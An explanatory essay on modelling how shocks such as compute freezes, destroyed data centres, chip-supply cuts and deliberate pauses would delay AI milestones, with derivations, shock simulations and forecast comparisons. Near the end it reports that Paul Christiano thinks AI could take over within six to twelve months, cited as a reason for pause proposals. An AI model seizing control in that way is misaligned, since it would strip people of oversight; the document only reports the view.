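A chip shortage stops the delivery of new chips, but developers keep doing research with the chips they already have, so the shortage can delay progress by less time than it lasts. In the AI Futures Model, with an early set of Kokotajlo's parameters, the automated coder arrives in early 2030. If compute stops growing at the start of 2029, the automated coder arrives in March 2031. By then the company has gone about 2.2 years without new chips and has made the progress that would normally take 1.2 years, so the shortage has delayed it by one year.

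Other shocks take away something different, and a simulation should treat them differently.

| Kind of shock | Example | What to change in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop | A treaty that halts all AI research | Add the length of the halt to every remaining milestone |
| Slowdown | A cap on the share of compute that goes to research | Stretch the time each step takes until the cap ends |
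| Loss of existing equipment | A war that destroys data centres | Cut the compute available per year, but keep the trained models and the software |
| Lower growth rate | A chip shortage or a collapse in investment | Keep today's compute and lower the path of future compute |

A modeller who is unsure where in the model a shock belongs can ask what the leading developer would have the day after it. After a stock-market crash, the developer would have the same chips, staff and models as before, and would lose only the planned data centres that it could no longer pay for. The crash would therefore lower the growth rate of compute, but only from when the cancelled data centres would have opened. Even with flat spending, compute would still grow by 40% a year if each dollar bought 40% more computation every year.

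Growth can also slow without any shock, and the baseline forecast should include that kind of slowdown. Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger projects take longer to get from plan to finished model, and that wary investors would rather fund several tenfold increases, checking the returns after each, than a single thousandfold one.

Slowdowns that don't reduce the supply of chips can affect different inputs. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, November 2026) compares a cap on research compute with a rule that lets developers use only older models for research. The cap slows progress immediately, while the rule has most of its effect later. In a simulation, the cap reduces compute for experiments, training and AI researchers. The rule reduces only the quality of AI labour, which matters more as AI does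 more of the work.

### When compute stops growing

The delay from a compute freeze depends heavily on when the freeze starts. In the same version of the AI Futures Model, a freeze at the start of 2027 delays the automated coder from 2030 to 2039. The company needs about twelve years to make the progress it would otherwise have made in three, a fourfold slowdown. The freeze that begins in 2029 slows progress less than twofold.

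The modellers' rough arithmetic for the 2027 case shows why a long freeze in compute growth delays research so much. From interviews and surveys, they estimate that ten times as much experiment compute yields about 2.5 times the research effort. They estimate that experiment compute grows about threefold a year, slowing to twofold by 2030, which adds roughly 30–55% to research effort each year. Growth in human staff adds another 10–20%. Compute therefore accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort, and a freeze leaves only the other 30%.

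The damage builds up gradually because the company starts the freeze with the same chips it would have had anyway, and only later lacks the ones it would have added. Software progress gradually falls towards 30% of its normal pace, averaging perhaps half that normal pace over the first twelve years. Training runs also stop growing, which lowers overall progress to about a quarter of its normal speed.

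Both freezes also lengthen takeoff itself. In the model, getting from the automated coder to superintelligence takes 1.33 years without a freeze, well over five years with the 2027 freeze, and four years with the 2029 freeze. The 2029 freeze therefore delays the automated coder by only a year but superintelligence by more than three. Adding a fixed number of months to every milestone can't reproduce this, so a modeller has to rerun the simulation with a flatter path for compute.

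### Compute already spent and compute still to come

The destruction of data centres is harder to model, because simulations track two quantities that are both called compute. One is a flow, the number of computations a developer's chips perform per year. The other is a stock, the total number of computations used to train its models so far. Destroying nine-tenths of the chips cuts the flow to a tenth but leaves the stock unchanged, because the developer still has its trained models.

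Davidson's model and the AI Futures Model both calculate effective compute by multiplying the stock of compute by the current efficiency of software. That works well while compute grows smoothly, but it represents a sudden cut poorly. Cutting the stock tenfold overstates the damage, because it makes the best AI ten times worse overnight, as if the company had to retrain it from scratch on a tenth of the budget.

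Cutting only what the company adds to its stock of past computation, while leaving the stock itself intact, understates how much the loss slows progress. The stock barely grows, but software keeps improving, and the calculation multiplies the whole stock by each improvement, as though a better training method discovered this year had also improved the training runs of five years ago. Software accounts for most of the growth in effective compute, so the calculated progress slows by only about half or less.

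The solution is to value each computation at the company's software efficiency when it ran. Suppose a company has 100 units of effective compute, normally adds 100 units of training a year, and doubles its software efficiency over the next year. A shock then cuts its training to 10 units a year. To keep the comparison simple, software improves at the same rate in every row.

| How the model treats the tenfold cut | Effective compute just after the cut | One year later |
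|---|---|---|
| Cuts the stock | 10 | 40 |
| Leaves the stock and multiplies it by current software | 100 | 220 |
| Values each computation at the software of its time | 100 | 114 |
| No cut, valued at the software of its time | 100 | 244 |

In the third row, software improves during the year, so the 10 new units count for about 14, while the old 100 still count for 100. The company keeps its best model but takes much longer to build a better one.

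### How a tenfold cut makes takeoff six times slower

A 2026 estimate uses this corrected accounting in the AI Futures Model to calculate how much a tenfold cut in research compute slows takeoff. Research compute includes what a company uses for experiments, for AI researchers and for training its leading models, and the estimate cuts all three in proportion. The median result is that takeoff becomes about six times slower, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. This slowdown factor, N, is how many times longer the same progress takes while a shock lasts.

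The derivation starts with the growth of effective compute. Each year's training adds to it in proportion to the computation done and the efficiency of the software, so

rate of progress = (training per year × software efficiency) ÷ effective compute

A tenfold cut in training per year makes the rate of progress fall tenfold at once. It then recovers part of the way, because software is now growing faster than effective compute, and that raises the fraction on the right. The recovery follows

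change in the rate of progress = rate of progress × (growth rate of the numerator − rate of progress)

Progress speeds up when the numerator grows faster than effective compute, making the bracket positive, and slows down when the numerator grows more slowly. If the number of chips stays fixed after the cut, only software can make the numerator grow, so the rate of progress settles at the growth rate of software. The remaining question is how much more slowly software improves after the cut.

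The growth rate of software efficiency is research effort divided by (software efficiency)^β, as in the AI Futures Model. The cut reduces research effort by a factor k, which is less than ten because researchers can get more out of each experiment when experiments are scarce. The survey figure for today would make k about 2.5.

The cut also has a less obvious effect. A company with fewer chips needs better software to reach the same capability, and better software is harder to improve. Rearranging the formula for the rate of progress gives the size of this effect:

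software efficiency = (rate of progress × effective compute) ÷ training per year

Compare the two companies when they have the same effective compute. The company that suffered the cut progresses N times more slowly and does a tenth of the training, so its software must be 10 ÷ N times as efficient. This makes each further improvement harder by a factor of (10 ÷ N)^β. Multiplying by the loss of research effort gives the total slowdown:

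N = k × (10 ÷ N)^β, or N = (k × 10^β)^(1 ÷ (1 + β))

With k at 2.5 and β at 1, N is the square root of 25, or 5. With β at 2, it is 6.3. If β were close to zero, the extra software would take no extra effort and N would equal k. If β were very large, better software could never make up for missing chips and N would be 10. N would also be 10, whatever β is, if research effort depended only on compute, because k would then be 10.

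Most of the uncertainty about N comes from the current rate of software progress, which nobody outside the companies can measure well. The faster software has improved for a given growth in research effort, the more slowly ideas are getting harder to find, and the smaller β and the slowdown are. Suppose research effort triples each year. If software efficiency also triples, β is 1. If it grows ninefold, β is 0.5, and with the same k the slowdown factor falls from 5 to 4. The other important source of uncertainty is k, which is based on a poll of AI researchers, few of whom have probably tried working with a tenth of their compute.

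The date of the cut has only a modest effect on N. With the other inputs at their medians, N is between 5.2 and about 6 for a cut at any point in takeoff. For a cut two years before the automated coder, N is about 5, perhaps because human labour still does more of the work then and experiments are less of a bottleneck.

Six looks low for a real shock, for two reasons. First, the calculation treats AI development as one continuous training run, so the company never has to train a new model from scratch, which would take far longer with a tenth of the chips. Second, it compares a company whose compute falls tenfold and stays there with one whose compute stays level. Without a shock, compute would normally keep growing, and a shock that destroys chips may also stop that growth.

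### The lost-time rule

Most shocks are temporary. To calculate the delay from a temporary cut, let L be the length of the cut in years and R be the progress remaining before a milestone, measured in years at normal speed.

During the cut the developer does L ÷ N years' worth of normal progress. If that isn't enough to reach the milestone, the developer has used up L years and made L ÷ N years of progress, so it has lost the difference:

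lost time = L − L ÷ N = L × (1 − 1/N)

If R is smaller than L ÷ N, the developer reaches the milestone before the cut ends. It takes R × N years where it would have taken R, and loses R × (N − 1). The end of the cut then makes no difference to that milestone. The two formulas agree when R is exactly L ÷ N, and on either side of that point the correct one is the smaller, so

lost time = the smaller of L × (1 − 1/N) and R × (N − 1)

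A two-year cut with a slowdown factor of 6 therefore causes a loss of 1.67 years if the milestone is far away. If only three months of progress remain (R = 0.25), the loss is 1.25 years. The table gives the loss from a two-year cut for the whole range of the estimate.

| Slowdown factor | 0.1 years of progress remaining | 0.25 years remaining | One year or more remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 1.43 |
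| 6 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Full stop | 2 | 2 | 2 |

When the milestone is a year or more away, the wide uncertainty about N hardly matters, because even a 3.5-fold slowdown wastes most of the two years. Close to the milestone, the loss varies almost threefold across the range of N. In the running example, each shock stops all progress for four years, so the loss is four years however little progress remains. Runs about to reach the milestone would lose less time under a fourfold or sixfold slowdown.

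The rule applies to each milestone separately. Suppose a two-year cut with N = 6 starts three months before takeoff was due to begin. It delays the opening milestone by 1.25 years. If the closing milestone was originally due two years after the opening one, it comes 1.67 years late, so takeoff lasts 2.42 years instead of two.

A permanent slowdown has no L, so the loss is R × (N − 1). Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a permanent cap that would limit AI companies to spending 15% of their compute on making AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the rapid, AI-driven part of progress by a year. In their illustration of a company's accounts, capabilities research takes 64% of compute, so the cap would cut it a little over fourfold. If k and β are set so that a tenfold cut gives a sixfold slowdown, N is about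 3 for this cut. A one-year delay would then mean that about half a year of normal progress remained in January 2027, which is in line with the project's forecasts for 2027.

The rule can understate or overstate the lost time. Progress falls tenfold at first and only later recovers to a sixth of its normal speed, so a brief cut loses slightly more time than the rule gives. But a company that has made do with few chips ends the cut with software up to 1.67 (10 ÷ 6) times better than it would normally have at that level of capability. When the chips come back, it can use that software at full scale and catch up a little. If software improves tenfold per year, this recovers up to about 0.2 years. Neither correction is large compared with the uncertainty about how long a shock lasts. Unused chips that pile up during a pause could reduce the lost time much more.

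### Losing the chips and losing the supply

L is the time until the developer's compute is back to normal, which may be long before or long after the event ends. If compute triples every year, a developer with 100 units today would have 300 in a year, of which 200 would be new. Suppose it loses 90 of its 100 units but deliveries continue on schedule. After one year it has 210 units, or 70% of what it would have had, and after two years it has 810 instead of 900. If the slowdown factor shrinks as the chips arrive, the developer loses roughly eight months in total.

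If the supply of new chips stops as well, the developer stays at 10 units while its baseline rises to 300 after one year and 900 after two, so the tenfold cut becomes a ninetyfold one. Even if deliveries then resume at the rate they would have reached anyway, the developer still has to rebuild its stock. By the same rough arithmetic, a two-year interruption delays it by about 2.6 years.

A 2026 model of attacks on national AI programmes produces the same pattern in far more detail. It uses the AI Futures Model's equations for software and compares the date of superintelligence with and without the attack. Losing only existing compute, even most of it, causes a small delay because each year's new chips outnumber the old ones. The largest delay from losing only the chip supply is nearly ten times as long.

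Timing matters as much. Losing the chip supply causes the longest delay early on, when the country has yet to receive most of the compute it will need. Near the end it causes little delay, because the country already has the necessary chips. If the country also loses most of its existing compute, the delay shrinks more slowly as superintelligence approaches, because the country needs new chips and can't get them. In one set of results, losing 90% of the leading developer's compute together with the supply chain delays superintelligence by about 7.5 years if it happens early, and by about six months if it happens just before training would have finished. In every case modeled, an attack in the last year of development causes a delay of at most three years.

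The lost-time rule gives a similar shape. When N is 6, a loss of six months corresponds to an R of 0.1, or about five weeks of remaining progress. But the model assumes that the country keeps to its original building plans as far as it can. Investors and insurers might well refuse to pay for new data centres after an attack, and the country would then lose growth in compute as well as existing compute.

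### If capability grows only as fast as compute

In the AI Futures Model, software can keep improving for years on a fixed number of chips. The model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) implies that capability stops growing soon after compute does. The paper forecasts a measure of capability called the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that an AI agent should complete with a given reliability. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours.

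In the model, the time horizon depends on effective compute. Algorithms improve according to nearly the same law as in the AI Futures Model, but experiments are the only input:

growth rate of algorithms = constant × (experiment compute)^λ ÷ (algorithm quality)^β

The exponent λ determines how much it helps to run more experiments. If experiment compute grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of algorithms settles at λ ÷ β times that rate. At that point the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so the fraction stays constant. If training and experiments also take fixed shares of research compute, training compute and algorithms both grow at rates proportional to the growth rate of research compute.

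One step remains, from effective compute to time horizon. Between 2019 and 2025 both the time horizon and compute grew at constant rates. Whitfill and colleagues infer that a given percentage increase in effective compute always produced the same percentage increase in the time horizon. This gives their main result:

growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of research compute

Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the time horizon, and a two-year freeze in compute delays progress by two years. The second result overstates the delay from a sudden freeze because it ignores the time that algorithms take to adjust. With β at 1 and algorithms improving 3.5-fold a year, close to the paper's estimate, the growth rate of algorithms would take around ten months to halve after compute stopped growing. The formula also can't handle destroyed data centres, because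 it wrongly implies that a sudden fall in compute would shorten the time horizon of models that already exist.

To test the link between compute and time horizon, Whitfill and colleagues compared language models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share algorithms but differ in training compute, so any difference between them should come from compute. If the theory is right, a plot of the logarithm of time horizon against the logarithm of compute should show a straight line for each family, with the same slope. Across 30 data points and about four orders of magnitude of compute, a single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after they corrected for some models having too little training data for their size.

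The test supports the theory only weakly. It covers two model families, and the line flattens somewhat among the largest models. The researchers estimated Qwen's time horizons from other benchmarks and measured Llama's less carefully than METR normally would. The test also covers only the step from effective compute to time horizon, so it can't show whether experiments are the only thing that improves algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues don't regard it as decisive.

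The forecast starts with an estimate of OpenAI's past research spending, based partly on its tax filings and converted from dollars into computation. It then uses the company's own spending projections to 2030 and assumes that growth continues at the 2029–2030 rate after that. On this path, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. The slowdown delays AI with a 50% time horizon of one month by four years, from 2029 on the old trend to 2033. It delays a one-month horizon at 80% reliability by seven years. The second delay is longer because AI reaches the stricter milestone later, after making a larger share of the progress at the slower rate.

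These long delays depend on the assumption that better AI doesn't speed up the research that improves it. In a software-only acceleration, AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed number of chips. The equation above has no term for human or AI researchers. If experiment compute is constant, the top of the fraction stays fixed while the bottom keeps rising, so progress can only slow down. Whitfill and colleagues state this limitation and offer the model only for the period before such an acceleration begins.

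Whether a software intelligence explosion could begin depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* models this with a standard economic formula, where ρ measures how easily labour and compute substitute for each other. When ρ is negative, research on a fixed number of chips has a maximum speed, even with unlimited AI researchers. If labour and compute matter equally at the start, that maximum is 2^(−1/ρ) times today's speed. This is about six times today's speed if ρ is −0.4, a value economists have estimated for American manufacturing, and 32 times if ρ is −0.2.

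The post argues that ρ for AI research probably lies between −0.2 and 0, so that compute would hold back an acceleration only in its later stages. Factory studies measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster thinkers. More efficient algorithms also let a company run more experiments on the same chips. Even so, the post gives only a 10–40% chance that effective compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. One commenter objected to the formula itself because, applied to a world with a single slow AI researcher, it would have implied the absurd result that billions of superintelligences could speed up progress only about fourfold.

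*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with seven months in the data that Whitfill and colleagues used. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Doubling every seven months would have brought it to about seven hours by November 2026, but public models reached up to 27 hours on METR's new tasks.

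The compute-only model can explain this if compute has been growing almost twice as fast in logarithmic terms, for example eightfold a year where it used to triple. The other explanation is that AI is now contributing to the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) supports this by attributing most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. But the evidence is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. Even if AI is helping with research, that doesn't mean it could keep accelerating without more chips.

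The faster trend changes the forecast delay even if Whitfill and colleagues are right about compute. If the 50% horizon doubles every 3.6 months from 27 hours, it would reach a working month, about 167 hours, around September 2027. OpenAI's projected slowdown starts in 2028, so it would not delay this milestone.

That date depends on how well the benchmark reflects real work. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 either way. At the current pace, an error of that size would move the date by about four months. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that at 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its internal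 work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap takes five doublings to close, or about 18 months at METR's pace. If the gap is similar at 50% reliability, AI would reach a one-month horizon on real research in 2029, after the slowdown in compute had begun.

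## How delays change the forecast of arrival dates

To add shocks to an arrival forecast, a modeller needs only a shock rate, the time lost to each shock and the baseline arrival time from each run.

### Adding shocks to one run

Take the run in the running example that reaches the opening milestone after ten years of uninterrupted progress. Shocks come at 5% a year, so this run has half a shock on average. If the rate is constant, the number it actually gets follows the Poisson distribution:

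chance of exactly k shocks = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

where m is the shock rate multiplied by the baseline arrival time, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (0! counts as 1). With m at 0.5, the run has a 60.7% chance of no shock, 30.3% of one, 7.6% of two and 1.4% of three or more. Each shock stops progress for four years, so the run arrives in year 10, 14, 18 or later, and in year 12 on average.

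The full procedure is short:

1. Take the baseline arrival time of one run.
2. Draw a number of shocks from the Poisson distribution above.
3. Add the lost time from each shock.
4. Do the same for every other run with fresh draws, then read the percentiles off the new dates.

The timing of each shock can also matter, because the shock rate changes over time or because a shock close to the milestone causes a shorter delay. In that case the modeller replaces step 2 with random waiting times. If the first waiting time is 7.1 years, the ten-year run stops with 2.9 years of progress left and starts again in year 11.1. If the next waiting time is longer than 2.9 years, the run reaches the milestone in year 14.

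### Why the earliest dates barely move

Pick any date t years from now and consider only the runs that arrive by then in the baseline. Those that meet no shock still arrive on time. A run due after T years has a chance of e^(−rate × T) of meeting none, and because T is no greater than t, this chance is at least e^(−rate × t). At least that share of the runs must therefore still arrive by year t, which gives a limit on the damage:

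fraction of arrivals by year t lost to shocks ≤ 1 − e^(−rate × t)

If shocks occur at a rate of 5% a year, they can reduce the chance of arrival within one year by at most 4.9% in relative terms, and the chance of arrival within two years by at most 9.5%. For example, a 20% chance of arrival within two years could fall no lower than 18.1%.

This limit holds whether the shocks last four years or forty, because the proof counts only the runs that have no shocks. A forecaster who cares only about the next few years can therefore skip the hard step of estimating lost time and concentrate on the shock rate.

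The average delay behaves differently:

average delay = rate × lost time per shock × baseline arrival time

In the running example, each year of baseline progress adds an average of 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 years of delay. A run due in one year arrives 2.4 months late on average, although 95% of such runs aren't late. A run due in forty years arrives eight years late on average, and only 14% arrive on time.

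### The running example with shocks

The table shows the results of applying the procedure to all ten baseline runs. The percentages are exact because there are few enough arrival times to add up the Poisson probabilities by hand.

| Chance of arrival | Baseline | With shocks | Fraction lost | Most that shocks could remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By year 2 | 20% | 18.6% | 7% | 10% |
| By year 5 | 50% | 43.6% | 13% | 22% |
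| By year 10 | 70% | 62.6% | 11% | 39% |
| By year 25 | 90% | 82.4% | 8% | 71% |
| Mean arrival | 11.2 years | 13.4 years | | |

The loss is close to the limit at year 2, because a four-year stop pushes any affected run past the deadline. At year 25 it is far below the limit, because most affected runs have had time to recover.

Shocks reduce the probability of arrival by year 10 about as much as the probability of arrival by year 25 (7.4 and 7.6 percentage points). But they move the late end of the forecast by many more years than the early end. In the baseline, 90% of runs have arrived by year 25, while with shocks this takes until year 40. Arrivals in the right tail are spread so thinly that a small loss of probability corresponds to a long delay. The example exaggerates this jump because no baseline run arrives between years 25 and 40, but any forecast with a long right tail will show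 something similar.

Multiplying every date by 1.2, instead of using random draws, gives the correct mean of 13.4 years but understates the chance of early arrival. Real shocks don't affect most early runs and delay a few by years, whereas multiplying gives every run a small delay. A run due in year 2 moves to year 2.4, and the chance of arrival by year 2 comes out at only 10% instead of 18.6%.

Adding shocks to a single "typical" run is no better. As in Davidson's model, the run with median inputs may not match the median of all the runs, and a single run doesn't show their spread.

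### Shocked runs among the late arrivals

Shocks don't cause most late arrivals in the example, although 76% of runs that arrive after year 10 meet at least one shock, compared with about 35% of all runs. In the baseline without shocks, 30% of runs arrive after year 10. Adding shocks raises this to 37.4%, so four-fifths of the late runs would have been late anyway.

Shocks are common in late runs mainly because slow runs leave more time for one to occur. A run that needs 25 years of progress has a 71% chance of at least one shock, and a run that needs 40 years has an 86% chance. In about 74% of late runs with a shock, takeoff would have arrived after year 10 even without the shock. So if takeoff hasn't begun by the late 2030s and there has been a war by then, people may well overestimate how much of the delay the war caused.

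### A milestone due within a year or so

The November 2026 forecasts leave very little time for shocks to occur. At a shock rate of 5% a year, delays could at most lower the 35–65% chance that Lifland and colleagues give for top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 to 33–61%. Even at 11% a year, the rate Manifold's traders imply for Taiwan alone, they could lower it only to 31–57%. Both reductions are much smaller than the forecast's own 30-point range.

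Mowshowitz reports that Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Shocks matter more for a forecast like this. Over four years, a 5% annual shock rate could remove up to 18% of the arrivals.

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that when many people expected takeoff around 2027, it was reasonable to think a war unrelated to AI was unlikely to start before then, but that the danger became more relevant as forecasts moved into the 2030s. Some forecasts have since moved back to 2027, and the argument is much weaker for people who hold them.

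A forecaster whose median is next year can ignore shocks when giving that median, but still needs to account for them in the 90th percentile. Lifland's 90th percentile in August 2026 was October 2070, about 44 years away. At 5% a year, a period that long would have 2.2 shocks on average, and about a one in nine chance of having none.

### Shocks during recovery and shocks without recovery

In the example so far, no shock can strike while progress is stopped. That keeps the arithmetic simple, but a financial crash could easily follow a war. Suppose each further shock adds its own four years to the stop. A four-year stop then brings 0.2 further shocks on average, each of those brings another 0.2, and the total is 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + … = 1.25. Each original shock now costs five years instead of four. The mean wait becomes 1.25 times the baseline instead of 1.2 times, or 14.0 years instead of 13.4.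 In general,

mean wait = baseline mean ÷ (1 − rate × lost time per shock)

A second shock might instead hit during the four-year recovery from the first and only restart it, as a second strike on a half-rebuilt factory would. *A Utilization Model for Optimization of Checkpoint Intervals* (Jayasekara, Harwood and Karunasekera, 2019) makes this assumption about computers that fail again while restarting. The multiplier is then e^(rate × lost time), or 1.22.

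At a shock rate of 5% a year, the choice between the three versions hardly matters. At 11% a year, the multiplier is 1.44 if no shocks occur during recovery, 1.55 if shocks overlap and 1.79 if their delays add up. If shocks came every four years and each added four years, the last version would have no finite mean, because new delays would arrive as fast as old ones ended.

Some shocks might end AI progress for good, for example a nuclear war that destroys industrial civilization. If every shock in the example did this, takeoff would never arrive in 35% of runs. The chance of arrival by year 2 would still be 18.6%, the same as with four-year stops, but the chance by year 25 would be 63.8% instead of 82.4%. The example's rate of 5% a year is surely far too high for permanent shocks. If one shock in ten were permanent, takeoff would never arrive in about 5% of runs. In either case the mean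 arrival time no longer exists, so it is better to report the share of runs in which takeoff never arrives and give percentiles across all runs.

### Shocks that destroy all progress

A shock that wipes out all progress and forces developers to start again falls between a temporary stop and a permanent one. Computer engineers face the same problem when a machine crashes and loses its work. *Completion times of jobs on two-state service processes and their asymptotic behavior* (Baykal-Gürsoy, Figueroa-Candia and Duan, 2025) traces the study of this problem to work by Gaver in the 1960s, which distinguished three things a machine can do after a breakdown. It can resume the job where it stopped, restart the same job from the beginning, or replace it with a different job of random length.

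The running example uses the resume rule, but a modeller can accidentally apply the replace rule by drawing a new baseline arrival time after each shock. If shocks destroy progress but don't stop work, this mistake lowers the mean arrival in the example from 11.2 years to 10.7, so disasters appear to speed AI up. This happens because shocks mostly strike slow runs, and a new draw usually turns a slow run into a faster one. According to *First passage under stochastic resetting in an interval* (2018), restarting can speed up completion in this way when the standard deviation of the completion time is greater than its mean. In the example, the standard deviation is 11.8 years, just above the mean. With the four-year stops put back in, the faulty simulation gives a mean of 12.8 years instead of the correct 13.4, an error that is easy to miss.

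To model a true restart, each run has to keep its own baseline time T and repeat it until it gets through without a shock. Any one attempt succeeds with a chance of e^(−rate × T), so the average number of failed attempts is e^(rate × T) − 1. A failed attempt wastes less than T years, because the shock strikes partway through. Jayasekara and colleagues work out the average waste:

average waste per failed attempt = (e^(rate × T) − rate × T − 1) ÷ (rate × (e^(rate × T) − 1))

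Multiplying this by the number of failed attempts and adding T for the attempt that succeeds gives a much simpler formula:

average time with restarts = (e^(rate × T) − 1) ÷ rate

At a failure rate of 5% a year, a ten-year run fails an average of 0.65 times before it succeeds and loses 4.6 years each time, so it takes 13.0 years in total. A forty-year run fails 6.4 times on average, loses 13.7 years each time and takes 128 years.

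| Effect of each shock | By year 2 | By year 5 | By year 10 | By year 25 | Mean arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shocks | 20% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 11.2 years |
| Four-year stop | 18.6% | 43.6% | 62.6% | 82.4% | 13.4 years |
| Four-year stop, and further shocks add to it | 18.6% | 43.5% | 61.6% | 81.6% | 14.0 years |
| All progress lost, work restarts at once | 19.0% | 45.8% | 63.8% | 79.5% | 23.8 years |
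| Progress ends for good | 18.6% | 43.1% | 56.3% | 63.8% | none |

Up to year 5, the forecasts under the four kinds of shock stay within three percentage points of one another. At first, a total loss of progress sets runs back slightly less than a four-year stop, because a run with only six months of work to lose can redo it in six months. Larger differences appear in the right tail, where the slowest runs keep losing decades of work.

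Asmussen, Fiorini and colleagues (2007), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Total Times For Jobs That Must Start Over*, proved that if there is no upper limit on how long the job itself can take, the total time with restarts is always heavy-tailed, whatever the pattern of failures. That means the chance of still waiting after x years eventually falls more slowly than it would at any fixed percentage a year.

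For jobs of a known length, the chance of still waiting falls by a fixed percentage a year in the long run, and that percentage is smaller for longer jobs. With shocks at 5% a year, it is about 16% for ten-year jobs and 1% for forty-year jobs. If jobs can be of any length, some have a percentage arbitrarily close to zero, and after a long enough wait these are nearly the only ones left.

The average can even become infinite. Sodre (2018), in *Asymptotic efficiency of restart and checkpointing*, shows that when the baseline time and the wait for a shock are both exponentially distributed, the average is infinite if shocks come at least as often as completions would. With the example's baseline mean of 11.2 years, completions come at 8.9% a year. Shocks at 5% a year raise the average to about 25 years, and shocks at 11% a year make it infinite. If the baseline is heavy-tailed, as a lognormal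 distribution is, any constant shock rate above zero makes the average infinite.

None of this happens when runs resume where they stopped, and the average is then 1.2 times the baseline. Baykal-Gürsoy and colleagues found that restarts can produce very heavy tails even if the machine keeps working slowly through each breakdown, so the tails come from losing progress rather than from stopping.

Total loss is only an upper bound on the damage a recoverable shock could do to AI progress. Trained models are files, and a company can keep copies in several countries. The methods for making them are in published papers and in the heads of thousands of researchers. Engineers protect unfinished work in the same way by saving copies, called checkpoints. If a forty-year run saved its progress once a year, no single shock could erase more than a year's work, and the run would take 41 years on average,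 instead of 128 without checkpoints. AI research is much closer to this case than to total loss. The nearest thing to a total loss would be the dispersal of Taiwan's chip engineers, because others would have to rediscover their unwritten knowledge, but even that would affect only one of the inputs to AI.

If each total loss also brings a four-year stop, the mean time to arrival in the example is 28.5 years. For shocks of this length and frequency, the true mean should be between 13.4 and 28.5 years, and is probably very near 13.4.

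### When early dates do move

The limit on how far early dates move assumes that no shock has begun yet, that the rate of shocks is constant, and that a shock is no more likely when AI is close to the milestone. If any of these assumptions is false, early dates can move a lot.

If a four-year halt began today, takeoff would arrive four years later in every run. The chance of arrival by year 2 would fall from 20% to zero, and by year 5 from 50% to 10%, but by year 25 it would fall only from 90% to 80%. A modeller should add the length of such a halt directly to every arrival date and use random draws only for the shocks that may follow.

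Risk concentrated in the near future has a milder effect of the same kind. If the rate varies over time, the modeller replaces rate × t in the limit with the expected number of shocks up to year t. The running example has one expected shock in twenty years. If half of that risk fell in the first two years, the chance of arrival by year 2 would be 13.9% instead of 18.6%.

The risk of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan now seems a little further off. American officials believe an invasion before 2028 is increasingly unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). Anti-corruption purges have slowed the Chinese military's preparations and left its top commission with only two active members, down from seven. Beijing also wants to see whether Taiwan's 2028 election produces a friendlier government. If the ruling party wins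 a fourth term, China may increasingly look to force. The officials spoke anonymously, and their assessment could change quickly.

A modeller might represent the rising risk of a Taiwan conflict with a rate of 1% a year until the end of 2027 and 8% a year after that. Counting from December 2026, such a conflict could then remove only about 1% of arrivals due by the end of 2027, but up to 22% of those due by the end of 2030. These rates are illustrative, but if most of the danger comes after 2027, the shock will remove even fewer of the earliest arrivals than it would at a constant rate.

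The assumption that shocks are unrelated to AI progress seems the most likely to fail. Rapid progress could provoke a halt, and then the fastest runs would be no safer than the slow ones. Suppose governments impose a four-year halt just before the milestone in 30% of runs, regardless of their speed, and there are no other shocks. The chance of arrival by year 2 falls from 20% to 14%, and by year 5 from 50% to 38%. Both are lower than with random shocks at 5% a year. But the chance of arrival by year 25 is 87%, higher than with random shocks, and the mean arrival time is only 12.4 years. Provoked halts reduce the early chances more than random shocks do, and the later chances less, because each run faces the risk of a halt only once, however many years it takes.

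People are already calling for such halts because progress is fast. After publishing their forecast for 2027, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement. They argue that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that China could probably steal the recipe for training one. Mowshowitz reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months, has also called for a pause. A plan described in Axios' *First look* (July 2026) recommends that the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown, so that development takes many years, perhaps a decade, instead of a single year.

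These are only proposals, and the number of them is weak evidence of whether a government will adopt one. But the November forecast leaves out deliberate halts, so they are the most important shock to add. If there were a 20% chance of a halt that began before top-expert-dominating AI arrived and lasted past 2027, the forecast of 35–65% would fall to 28–52%. Random shocks at 11% a year could not change it that much. A modeller should draw this kind of halt once per run and tie it to a level of capability, because with a yearly rate the fastest runs could finish before a halt began.

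### Checking the simulation

A shock simulation with errors in its code often still produces believable forecasts, so the code is worth testing. One test is to set the shock rate to zero and check that every run returns exactly its baseline date. Comparing only percentiles isn't enough, because two errors can cancel out in a percentile.

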